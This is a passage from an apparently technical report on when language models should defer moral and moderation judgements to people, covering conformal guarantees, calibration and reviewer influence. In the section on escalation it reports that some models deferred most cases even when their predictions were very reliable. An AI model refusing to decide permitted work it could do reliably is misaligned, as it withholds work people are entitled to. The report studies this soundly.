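The gap is larger on contested dilemmas partly because of arithmetic, since a model that always gave the majority verdict would have no gap when people were unanimous and a gap of 50 points when they were evenly split. The observed gap was 34 points, so the GPT models' answers did vary somewhat on contested dilemmas. If people split exactly evenly, a gap of 34 points means that the model gave its more common verdict about 84% of the time on average. The models' answers must have been almost unanimous on the clearest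 dilemmas, so repeated sampling seems to provide some information about which cases are contested.

How useful that is depends on how the model's answers vary across dilemmas. If it splits 84–16 on every contested dilemma, a strict enough threshold would defer them all. But the average would be the same if the model always gave the same answer on about two thirds of them and split evenly on the rest, and then no threshold could separate those two thirds from the clear cases.

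### Recognising a moral question and ranking moral cases

One recent result seems to contradict all this. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked models to predict a human decision and then choose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. One of their datasets was the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The six models they tested on it deferred 68% to 100% of the dilemmas.

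Deferring so many cases was reasonable. When the prompt included a hint about how people tend to decide, the models predicted 61% to 70% of the choices correctly. At 70% accuracy, if nothing distinguishes one case from another, deferring them all is better whenever an error is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a referral.

General caution explains some of the deferral. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave the models four ordinary tasks, such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would defer half the time. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, so they tended to defer most cases even when their predictions were very reliable. Their deferral on the Moral Machine is therefore weak evidence that moral questions in particular make them cautious. Qwen3.5-9B is better evidence because its estimate was only 56%,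 so it usually preferred to act on the ordinary tasks, yet it deferred about 70% of the moral dilemmas.

Recognising that a question is moral doesn't help a model decide which moral questions to defer. Suppose 20 of every 100 dilemmas are contested, and a model defers 95 of the 100 simply because they are dilemmas. On average, one of the five it keeps will be contested, the same proportion as in the full set. If reviewers can handle only 30 cases, knowing that all 100 are dilemmas doesn't help the model choose which 30 to send. A moral classifier receives only moral questions, so a signal that responds only to the subject would be the same for every case.

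On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the models seem to defer more in response to the subject than to the difficulty of each case. Adding the hint changed the deferral rate by three percentage points or less for five of the six models, even though it came with a figure for how often it was right. Without the hint, Mistral Small 24B deferred every dilemma, so its deferrals cannot have distinguished the contested ones from the rest.

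How the choice is presented to the model also matters. Llama 3.3 70B was among the models that hardly ever chose to flip a coin to decide who gets a kidney, yet it deferred at least 97% of the Moral Machine dilemmas. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that escalation gives the decision to a person instead of leaving it to chance.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, found that the model's role has a similar effect. They gave five models questions on which people disagree, including 143 moral dilemmas. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and could call a question debatable, though GPT-4o often picked a side in early tests without that option. All five were much less neutral when they compared arguments for the two sides, even though they could declare a tie. On moral dilemmas, a model was also less neutral when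 it judged a debate between two copies of itself than when it answered directly.

The benchmark contains only disputed questions, so a model that called everything debatable would get a perfect score for neutrality. A test for deferral also needs clear cases, to show whether the model can distinguish them from disputed ones. Still, the results suggest that an operator should measure uncertainty with the prompt and role the model will have in use. A system that compares arguments for "acceptable" and "wrong" may be much more decisive than a chatbot answering the same question.

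### Calibration on clear and messy cases

Good calibration on an easy dataset can also mislead. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) asked four models for a verdict and a stated confidence on ETHICS, which leaves out ambiguous dilemmas, and on Scruples, a collection of stories from the same Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. The table shows each model's results with its most accurate prompt on each dataset.

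| Model | ETHICS accuracy | ETHICS calibration gap | Scruples accuracy | Scruples calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 0.03 | 60% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 0.09 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 0.06 | 60% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% | 0.07 | 59% | 0.24 |

GPT-4.1 had the best calibration on ETHICS and the worst on Scruples. An operator who chose a model and a fixed threshold using ETHICS alone might have picked GPT-4.1, then found its confidence unreliable on the everyday conflicts in Scruples. Across the three most accurate prompts for each model, the calibration gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.09 on ETHICS and from 0.10 to 0.44 on Scruples.

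Disagreement between people is only one possible cause. The Scruples stories are also longer, and the models had to choose among five verdicts instead of two, although Thomas and colleagues reduced these to "at fault" and "not at fault" when measuring calibration. Prompts also made a large difference. Claude's gap was 0.10 with a prompt that included five worked examples from the same dataset, and 0.20 with another prompt. Even a small gap would not show that the model was less confident on the stories that divided people, because calibration doesn't measure ranking.

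### What a guarantee does with a poor signal

A guarantee on the error rate remains valid however badly confidence tracks difficulty, but the system may satisfy it by deferring the wrong cases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are contested. The model matches the majority on 160 of these and on 776 of the 800 clear cases, so it makes 64 errors. The operator wants at most 5% of the kept verdicts to be wrong. Ignoring sampling error, compare two confidence scores:

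- **A score that finds contested cases** gives them the lowest confidence but can't tell which of them the model got wrong. The system has to defer 94 of them to bring the error rate down to 5%.
- **A score that reacts to odd wording** gives the lowest confidence to 40 strangely worded clear cases, which happen to include all 24 errors on clear cases. Deferring those 40 leaves 40 errors in 960 verdicts, or 4.2%.

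Both systems meet the target. The second decides more cases itself, so an operator who wanted the highest acceptance rate would choose it, even though it decides all 200 contested cases and sends 40 easy ones to people. This happens because the target counts only disagreements with the majority.

Scoring each verdict against that of a randomly chosen person would reveal the problem, as in the earlier example with 65–35 splits. If people split 60–40 on the contested cases, the second system would get at least 88 of its 960 verdicts wrong on average, or more than 9%.

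An operator can also test directly whether the model's confidence tracks human disagreement. The operator chooses a few hundred cases at random, before the model sorts them, and collects several people's verdicts on each. The operator then measures how often the model gives a contested case lower confidence than a clear one. A result of 50% would mean that confidence carries no information about disagreement.

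## Which signals find contested cases better than confidence?

A deferral rule can rank cases by a score designed to find disagreement instead of by the model's confidence. The guarantees still hold, as long as the operator fixes the score before looking at the calibration labels. In some tests such scores do much better than confidence. But most of the evidence comes from content moderation, and no signal tested so far picks out contested cases cleanly.

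### A guarantee for contested cases

The operator can make the guarantee apply specifically to contested cases. Suppose several people judge each calibration case, and they are substantially split on 200 of them. The operator sorts these 200 cases from lowest signal to highest and uses the 20th value as the threshold. The model then defers every new case whose signal is at least that high. A new contested case that is exchangeable with the 200 has at most a 20 in 201 chance of falling below the threshold, so on average people see at least 90% of contested cases. This is conformal prediction with a separate threshold for the label "contested".

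Even a useless signal would satisfy this guarantee, by deferring nearly every case. The usual measure of a signal's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a random contested case gets a higher value than a random clear one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the values in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, catching 90% of contested cases means deferring about 63% of clear cases at an AUROC of 0.75, and about 15% at 0.95.

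The operator has to use separate data to choose the signal, as with the choice of model. To limit errors as well, the operator can take fresh labelled cases, drop those the disagreement signal defers, and calibrate a confidence threshold on the rest.

### Learning from every vote

Some credal sets can distinguish cases that divide people from cases where the model can't predict what people think. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) built a model that can make the same distinction. They collected 32,766 stories from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues also used, with 626,714 verdicts from commenters and a median of eight per story.

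An ordinary classifier converts its raw outputs $z_j$ into one probability per verdict. This model instead computes $\alpha_j = e^{z_j}$ and uses these numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of vote shares is. Training raises the probability of the votes people actually cast. For a case with $N$ votes, $Y_j$ of them for verdict $j$, that probability is proportional to

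$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(N+\alpha_0)} \prod_j \frac{\Gamma(Y_j+\alpha_j)}{\Gamma(\alpha_j)}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_j \alpha_j,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The ratio $\alpha_j/\alpha_0$ is the ordinary probability of verdict $j$, and $\alpha_0$ measures how sure the model is about the vote shares.

With two verdicts, the model's estimate of the chance that two random people disagree is

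$$\frac{2\alpha_1\alpha_2}{\alpha_0(\alpha_0+1)}.$$

If both beta parameters are 20, the predicted chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is 49%, almost the maximum of 50%. If both are 0.2, it is only 14%, because the model predicts that nearly everyone will agree but leaves open which answer they will choose. Ordinary confidence is 50% in both cases. A person should probably see both, but only the first is likely to be contested.

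The model needs at least two votes on many of its training cases. With one vote per case, the formula reduces to $\alpha_j/\alpha_0$, so the data carry no information about $\alpha_0$.

The gains in prediction were small. Lourie and colleagues measured them with cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the verdicts people chose. On held-out stories, it fell from 1.046 for a model trained on majority labels to 1.030, while a model that predicted the true vote shares exactly would have scored about 0.742. In a separate comparison, an ordinary classifier trained on the vote shares did equally well, so the benefit seems to come from using all the votes. Lourie and colleagues did not test whether the estimated disagreement identifies contested stories. They also used early language models, and newer ones might predict the votes much better.

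Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, applies a similar idea to models that the operator cannot retrain. The model predicts how people will divide, and a small regression estimates how many real votes that prediction is worth. In a test with 500 weighted dice, the method separated disagreement from ignorance well. Estimated disagreement correlated at 0.45 with true disagreement, and estimated ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the model's actual error.

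On 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, Lail used estimated ignorance to choose which pairs should get more labels. This removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The regression had estimated that nearly every prediction was worth about five labels, so only the number of labels already collected distinguished the pairs. New moral cases have no labels yet, so this method would rank them almost as total uncertainty does, unless the model is clearly more reliable on some kinds of case than others.

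### Groups with different priorities

In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) represent moral uncertainty as a few classes of people, each weighing the same consequences differently. They asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 transport schemes. Each scheme raised or lowered vehicle tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. They then used a latent class model to estimate each class's size and priorities together, without assigning anyone to a class in advance.

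Martinho and colleagues used three classes to keep the result interpretable, although four or more scored better on a standard statistical criterion. About 14% of people cared almost only about lower tax, 65% wanted improvements in everything, especially fewer injuries, and 22% cared most about travel time.

Their system averages the classes' preferences, weighted by class size, and picks the option with the highest average. Despite the paper's title, it always chooses an option. In 5,000 random pairs of schemes, it disagreed with a one-class model on only 85, or 1.7%.

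The classes could still supply a deferral signal. For a scheme that cuts tax and travel time but causes more injuries and deaths, the published estimates imply support from about 92% of the first class, 3% of the second and 60% of the third, or about 28% of people overall. Averaging the preferences would reject the scheme. A deferring system could flag it as contested and show the reviewer which priorities conflict.

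This approach needs many choices from each person and cases that a few numbers can describe. The kidney choices fit that form, but a model would first have to extract numbers from a dilemma in ordinary language, and it could leave out what people disagree about.

### Predicting disagreement directly

Another option is to train a model to predict disagreement and put a conformal interval around the prediction, much as credal sets do for vote shares. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, score a comment's disagreement as

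$$d = 1 - 2\,\left|\bar a - \tfrac12\right|,$$

where $\bar a$ is the share of annotators who called it toxic. The score is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. One network predicts both the toxicity label and $d$. A moderator reviews the comment if its prediction set contains both labels or if the upper end of its disagreement interval exceeds a chosen limit.

If the intervals contain the annotators' score 90% of the time, at most 10% of all comments can be kept despite scoring above the limit. The proportion among kept comments can be higher, for the same reason that selective risk can exceed the miscoverage level.

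The intervals were wide, about 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the simplest method. That method gives every comment an interval of the same width, so a limit on the upper end is equivalent to a cut-off on the predicted score. When Villate-Castillo and colleagues set the cut-off to catch 85% of ambiguous comments, it also flagged about 56% of the others. An ordinary classifier's two-label sets caught at most about 45% of the ambiguous comments, so predicting disagreement helped. But the researchers used only comments with at least ten annotators, fewer than 400,000 of about 2 million, and collections of moral judgements often have fewer votes per case.

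Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compare a model with individual annotators by using the model's probabilities to compute a nonconformity score for each person's label. They also examine "ghost predictions", which are labels from the model that no annotator chose. In tests of four small open models on four moderation datasets, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they made ghost predictions. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to let a larger model decide cases where no annotator agreed with it, instead of deferring them to people.

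Lai and colleagues conclude that uncertainty rises with human disagreement, but the relationship varied greatly between datasets. For ghost predictions, they describe the strongest correlation with disagreement as negative, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They also report that the models resembled young men from sub-Saharan Africa least. About 22% of the 169 annotators in that group were among the quarter of annotators most similar to a model, compared with the 25% expected by chance, a difference of only about one standard error.

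The framework seems more useful for audits than for deferral, because a ghost prediction can be detected only after people have judged the case. If there are only two possible verdicts, a ghost prediction can occur only when all the annotators chose the other verdict, so it cannot identify a contested case.

### Breaking the question into parts

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, October 2026), a study of content moderation, compared confidence with a signal that needs no extra training. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. The sample included extra comments with mixed votes, and Yadav counted the quarter with the most evenly split votes as contested.

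The first signal was how close the model's probability of "toxic" came to 50%. The second was based on the model's answers to six narrower questions about severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content. Yadav calculated the entropy of each answer, which is highest when the probability is 50%, and averaged the six. Yadav calls this average a spread, but it measures how undecided the answers are, not how far apart they are.

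| Ranking of cases | AUROC for contested comments | Loss across referral rates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random order | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Best possible | – | 0.417 |

The model's confidence was no better than chance at finding contested comments. Random variation doesn't explain this, because the model's answers hardly changed when Yadav repeated the questions. A simple word-based classifier trained on the majority labels reached 0.70 using its own confidence.

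Poor calibration may explain much of the failure. When the model gave a 97% probability of "toxic", only 49% of raters agreed on average, so many of its most confident verdicts may have been on comments that divided people. Recalibrating the model against the raters' votes would move those verdicts towards 50% and could make confidence a much better signal. Yadav measured the cost of using recalibrated confidence, but not how well it finds disagreement.

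The last column shows why confidence remained the better guide to high-loss errors. Yadav set the loss at 5 for leaving a toxic comment up, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a referral, and treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was. If raters split evenly, removing the comment has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as a referral. If one rater in six calls it toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected loss of about 0.83, so a referral lowers the loss by about 0.33. The most contested comments were therefore not the ones most worth referring.

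Confidence kept the total penalty low partly by luck. A raw probability of 50% corresponded to a rater share of about 24%, fairly close to the one in six at which referral reduces the penalty most. Ranking comments by how close their recalibrated probability was to one in six worked equally well, and an operator with calibrated probabilities could use that rule directly. Across 15 combinations of penalties, confidence did best in all 12 where leaving a toxic comment up was at least three times as bad as removing a harmless one, and the sub-questions did best in the other three.

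The sub-questions failed in several tests. Three other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, had an AUROC of only 0.52, while any three of the original six reached at least 0.67. The six also scored 0.52 on 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset. They did worse than confidence for specialist toxicity models such as Google's Perspective, whose confidence already tracked disagreement fairly well.

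The size of the advantage also depended on the sample. On 435 comments that several models had scored, it shrank to 0.61 against 0.56 for the commercial model. The study also includes 14 leading models, but each gave only a single probability per comment, on 56 comments, so the study doesn't show whether sub-questions would help them.

For moral cases, the questions might ask whether an act harms someone, breaks a promise or treats people unfairly. The hate-speech result suggests that a plausible list of questions may not work, so an operator needs to test it against people's votes on the same kind of case.

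### Pooling opinions and evidence

Disagreement between models is another possible signal. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three language models debate exam questions for four rounds. Each model wrote out a probability for every answer. The system averaged these probabilities and applied split conformal prediction to the averages, with a separate threshold for each round. The coverage guarantee holds for any round chosen in advance, but not if the system stops at the first round that leaves a single answer.

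Agreement between the models was a poor sign that they were right. After the last round, they unanimously chose a wrong answer on 586 of 4,158 questions. With a 95% coverage target, the prediction sets held several answers for 81.9% of these questions and for 31.9% of those the models unanimously got right. A plain 95% threshold on the average probability flagged 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the unanimous correct answers, so the conformal step added a coverage guarantee but little ability to find errors. On law questions, the sets flagged 97.5% of the unanimous errors, but also 95.9% of the unanimous correct answers.

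An average also hides disagreement. Three models that each assign an answer a 70% probability produce the same average as two that assign it 95% and one that assigns it 20%. An operator looking for contested cases should keep each model's probabilities, preferably from before the debate. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models initially disagreed, 469 ended in a unanimous wrong answer after debate.

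Pooling models is also limited on moral questions because models can agree where people disagree. Russo and colleagues found that combining models barely improved the match with people's votes on contested dilemmas.

Combining different kinds of evidence did not help Saka predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights either. A language model scored each paragraph of a case's facts, and the system combined the scores with several mathematical rules. Compared with the models' direct probabilities, the combination lowered AUROC for violations by 0.068 with GPT-5.5 and 0.014 with Claude, and nearly tripled Claude's calibration gap.

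One cause was a rule that started from the 89.8% base rate and treated any paragraph that scored lower as evidence against a violation. In one case, nine paragraphs scored between 0.56 and 0.97, and the rule combined them into a 12% probability of a violation. Their simple average was 79%, and the Court found a violation. Another rule, Dempster–Shafer combination, had an AUROC of 0.541 and was wrong on about three quarters of the cases it decided.

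Saka removed the Dempster–Shafer rule and argues that the remaining combination is still better at deciding what to defer. With Claude, errors that reached no reviewer fell from 7.3% of all cases to 4.7%, but the system decided only 21.5% of cases, compared with 50.6% for Claude alone. About 22% of its decisions were wrong, compared with 14% for Claude alone, so it made fewer errors only because it decided fewer cases.

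For the rare cases without a violation, Saka's tuned system exceeded its error limit in 46% of random data splits because each split contained too few such cases. The test also provides no evidence about contested cases, since its labels record the Court's decisions, not how much people disagreed.

### "Conflicting" as a verdict

An operator could instead let the model answer that a case is contested. Some fact-checking datasets include a similar verdict, "conflicting", for claims with substantial evidence on both sides. Xu (2026) found in *Cherry-pick Override* that models underuse it. On 150 claims that annotators had labelled "conflicting", a panel of three models picked a side on 18.7%. Four newer models judging alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0%, although the prompt explained when to use the verdict and demonstrated it three times.

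Confidence does not reliably expose these errors. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu got better results by asking the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence had two sides. Two of them recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of the claims on which picking a side was correct. Only these two models met the conditions that Xu had set in advance for a valid test. Having models break a claim into parts also reduced the errors, but partly by making them call one-sided evidence conflicting.

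The moral equivalent would be to ask first whether an act is wrong and then, separately, whether people would disagree about it. The guarantee for contested cases could use the second answer as its signal. That signal would need its own test, because almost everyone can reach the same verdict on a dilemma even when there are strong considerations on both sides. Xu also notes that nobody has established how reliably annotators recognise conflicting evidence, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

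### Comparing the signals

For any of these signals, the guarantee covers contested cases only if several people judge each calibration case. The table shows what each signal needs before calibration.

| Signal | What it detects | Labels needed to build it | Closest evidence to moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on all votes | An expected split, separate from the model's own ignorance | At least two votes on many cases | Real moral stories, but no test of finding contested ones |
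| Latent classes | Conflicting priorities between groups | Many choices from each person | Transport schemes that affect deaths and injuries |
| Predicted disagreement | An expected split among annotators | Ten or more votes per case in the main test | Toxic comments |
| Sub-questions | Undecided answers about parts of the question | None | Toxic comments, with a failure on hate speech |
| Pooled model opinions | Doubt or disagreement among models | None | Exam questions |
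| Combined evidence scores | Doubt about a ruling | Past rulings | Human rights cases |
| Separate question about conflict | Considerations on both sides | None | Fact-checking |

For moral dilemmas, a model trained on all the votes looks like the best starting point, because it estimates disagreement directly and the Scruples data already contain the votes. Sub-questions and a separate question about disagreement take less work to set up, and an operator could test them on the same stories. Stories with dozens of votes would be best for that comparison, since a panel of eight is often more divided or more united than the community it came from.

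## What happens after a case reaches a person?

A guarantee on the model's verdicts covers only part of the system, because users also receive verdicts from reviewers. Suppose the model keeps 70% of cases and gets 5% of them wrong, while reviewers decide the other 30% and differ from the reference label 25% of the time. The error rate of the whole system is

$$0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.11.$$

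Reviewers account for about two thirds of that 11%. Halving the model's error rate would lower the total to about 9.3%, while halving the reviewers' disagreement would lower it to about 7.3%.

### Why reviewers differ from the majority

On a case that splits people 75–25, a randomly chosen reviewer gives the minority verdict one time in four, even if every reviewer is careful. A deferral rule that gets better at finding contested cases can therefore raise the reviewers' measured error rate.

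People also tend to struggle with the same cases as the model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people wildlife camera photographs that a model had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. The reference label was the consensus of several volunteers. Without seeing the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

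An operator who estimated reviewers' accuracy from ordinary cases would have greatly overestimated it on deferred ones. Individual volunteers matched the consensus on about 96% of the whole collection, but participants were right on only 58.4% of the deferred images when they saw no message from the model. The volunteers and participants were different people, and the researchers had picked deferred images so that the model was right on exactly half. Even so, the gap is large enough that operators should measure reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases.

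### What the reviewer sees

Knowing only that the model deferred can change a reviewer's answer. In the wildlife test, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.9% when participants learned that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated more because they expected a hard image.

Showing the prediction made people less accurate overall. When they saw it without being told that the model had deferred, people's accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on images the model got right and fell by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. At those rates, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. This model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred.

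A deferral message can also mislead people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. The system flagged some predictions as potentially harmful, and nearly all of these were wrong. For these, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. When they saw "the model defers to you" instead, they were right 55% of the time, but they missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI.

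Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so fatigue may explain part of the rise. Clinicians may also have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, since they could still see the model's predictions for the other conditions. Similarly, if a system reported that an act broke a promise but deferred on whether it harmed anyone, a moral reviewer could assume that it harmed no one.

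If there are only two possible verdicts, a reviewer learns little from the prediction set beyond the fact that the model deferred, because the set holds both verdicts or neither. With more verdicts, the set can rule some out. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether conformal sets help people on three tasks. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three guesses, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top three. The table gives the benefit of conformal sets in standard deviations of participants' accuracy.

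| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Average set size | Benefit over no help | Benefit over the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects photographed from odd angles | 83.3% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 67.2% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of named entity in a sentence | 91.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. But on the second and third tasks, people with conformal sets did worse than the model alone. On the comments, they reached 59.1%. The sets helped most when they held a single label, and a deferring system would have decided those cases itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing people sets on every case than for showing them only on deferred cases.

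Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that coverage does not settle what a decision maker should do with a prediction set, because the set does not rank its members. Suppose a reviewer initially gives an act a probability of 1/2 of being negative, 1/3 of being discretionary and 1/6 of being positive, and then sees a set with 95% coverage that leaves out "negative". The reviewer could divide the 95% in proportion to the original beliefs, which gives 63% for "discretionary" and 32% for "positive". Another reviewer might treat the two as equally likely, and neither approach follows from the coverage guarantee.

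A cautious reviewer could choose the verdict whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is optimal for someone who wants the best worst-case result. With only two possible verdicts, this rule would make the reviewer unnecessary. If wrongly approving an act is worse than wrongly condemning one, the rule condemns every act whose set contains both verdicts. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution compatible with the coverage guarantee, and designs the sets to suit that rule.

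A reviewer may also have information that the model lacks. If the description leaves out whether a neighbour agreed to lend a car, a reviewer can ask. The model's probability may then be a poor guide, even if it is well calibrated on the written descriptions. If the reviewer has no extra information, Hullman and colleagues would expect a good statistical model to predict at least as well. The reason for involving a person must then be something else, such as who is entitled to decide.

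None of these experiments tested moral judgement, but studies of moral advice suggest that reviewers should not see the model's preferred verdict before giving their own. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI model that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. *Justification optional* reports an experiment in which 1,269 people accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human adviser.

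People who give a verdict before seeing advice are only partly protected from its influence. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that people who had already made a moral decision were much less likely to stick to it when AI or human advice opposed it.

On deferred cases, this influence could easily do harm. Suppose the model's preferred verdict matches the majority on 55% of them, while reviewers working alone match it on 75%. If reviewers adopt the model's verdict in one case out of five, their rate of disagreement with the majority rises from 25% to 29%, and the whole system's error rate rises from 11% to 12.2%.

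### Seeing how other people split

Showing reviewers how other people voted has a similar drawback. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,159 people two everyday dilemmas each, drawn from 135 taken from the Reddit forum used in several of the studies above. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw some information, and answered again. A judgement counted as weakened if the verdict changed or the confidence fell.

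Among participants who saw what share of Reddit commenters disagreed with them, 15.9% of judgements weakened, compared with 5.3% in the control group, which saw nothing about other people's views. The rate was 27.3% for participants who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. The display contained no arguments, so participants learned nothing new about the dilemma itself.

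The display also made some people more confident. Among those whose confidence could still rise, 25.9% became more confident, compared with 8.6% in the control group. Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between these changes and the seriousness of the dilemma, and their results don't show whether the judgements improved. In 105 of the 135 dilemmas, 30% to 50% of commenters were in the minority, so most of the dilemmas resemble the cases that a deferral rule should send to a person.

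An operator who wants independent verdicts should collect them before showing reviewers the split. This matters most when a verdict will count as a vote on a panel or become a label for calibration. If five reviewers can see the earlier votes, their opinions are not independent, and a view held by 40% of people could look much rarer by the fifth vote. The operator could record each reviewer's first verdict for the data, then show the split, let the reviewer reconsider, and send the second verdict to the user.

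Usually nobody has voted on a new case yet, so the operator could show only a predicted split. That prediction would again let the model influence the person deciding the case.

### Protecting a reviewer's correct verdict

Some systems require the reviewer to choose an answer from the prediction set. This can raise average accuracy, but if the set omits the right answer, a reviewer who would have chosen it has to give a wrong one. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and shows how to limit it.

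They assume that taking away wrong options never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs only when

$$\hat Y = Y \quad\text{and}\quad Y \notin C(X),$$

where $\hat Y$ is the verdict the person gives without help. The operator can count such cases from unaided verdicts, without putting the system into use. If there are $k$ of them among $n$ calibration cases, conformal risk control allows any setting for which $(k+1)/(n+1)$ is at most the chosen limit. With 999 cases and a 1% limit, $k$ can be at most 9.

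Nobody can check the assumption directly, because that would require the same person to judge the same case with and without the set. A weaker assumption about average accuracy can be tested, but the bounds it gives on harm are often far apart. In tests on distorted photographs, every system that narrowed people's choices caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit.

With two possible verdicts, a set containing both cannot exclude the reviewer's answer. Harm occurs when a case is not deferred and the model gives a wrong verdict where a reviewer would have given the right one. With 999 calibration cases, an operator can limit such harm to 2% of all cases on average by choosing the most lenient threshold that produces at most 19 such errors among those cases. Every calibration case needs both a reviewer's verdict and a reference label from other people.

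The method of Straitouri and colleagues assumes that cases are drawn independently from an unchanging distribution and that labels contain no errors. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A moral verdict counts as right if it matches the reference label, so the method does not help a reviewer who rejects a prejudice that the annotators share.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the reviewer first proposes a set of answers, and the model can then remove some or add others. The operator uses calibration cases in which the reviewer included the correct answer to set the threshold for the reviewer's answers, and cases in which the reviewer missed it to set the threshold for all other answers. If the cases are exchangeable, the model keeps the correct answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when the reviewer proposed it,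 and adds it with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the reviewer missed it.

An operator could use this to decide when to ask for a second opinion. After the first reviewer gives a verdict, a second reviewer looks at the case if the final set contains any other verdict. But the model's probabilities may be nearly uninformative on deferred cases. If they were completely uninformative, recovering 80% of missed labels would mean adding the other verdict to about 80% of cases, so most cases would need a second reviewer.

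Noorani and colleagues also note that exchangeability can fail because people adapt to the system. A reviewer who learns that the model often adds a missing answer may start to propose fewer answers. Their adaptive version adjusts the thresholds as cases arrive, but it needs the reference label after every case. Getting that label for a moral verdict could mean convening a panel each time.

### One reviewer or several

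An operator with several reviewers can choose who reviews each case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that sends each deferred case to the expert with the best record of telling apart the labels in its prediction set. If the set contains two skin diseases, the method compares experts using only past cases where the expert's answer and the correct label were both among those two. In a test on images of skin lesions with simulated experts, it needed 840 labels per expert, compared with 8,000 for methods that train a deferral rule.

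When the only verdicts are "acceptable" and "wrong", every set with more than one verdict contains both. The method would therefore send every deferred case to the same person, whoever agrees most often with the reference label. That reviewer would soon be overloaded, and people with minority views would never decide a case.

The reason for the deferral may be a better guide to who should review the case. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) separates abstention on unfamiliar cases from abstention on ambiguous ones, as Hendrickx and colleagues do. An unfamiliar question about a medical device could go to someone who understands the device, while a familiar question that divides people could go to a panel.

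*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses prediction sets to choose a group of experts for each case. In simulations with real people's labels for photographs, this was more accurate than simpler ways of choosing a group. For moral cases, a random panel has the advantage that it doesn't select people for agreeing with the majority.

The table shows how a randomly chosen panel that decides by majority vote would change the 11% error rate. In the second column, people split 75–25 on every deferred case. In the third, they split 90–10 on half of them and 60–40 on the rest, so a single reviewer still differs from the majority 25% of the time.

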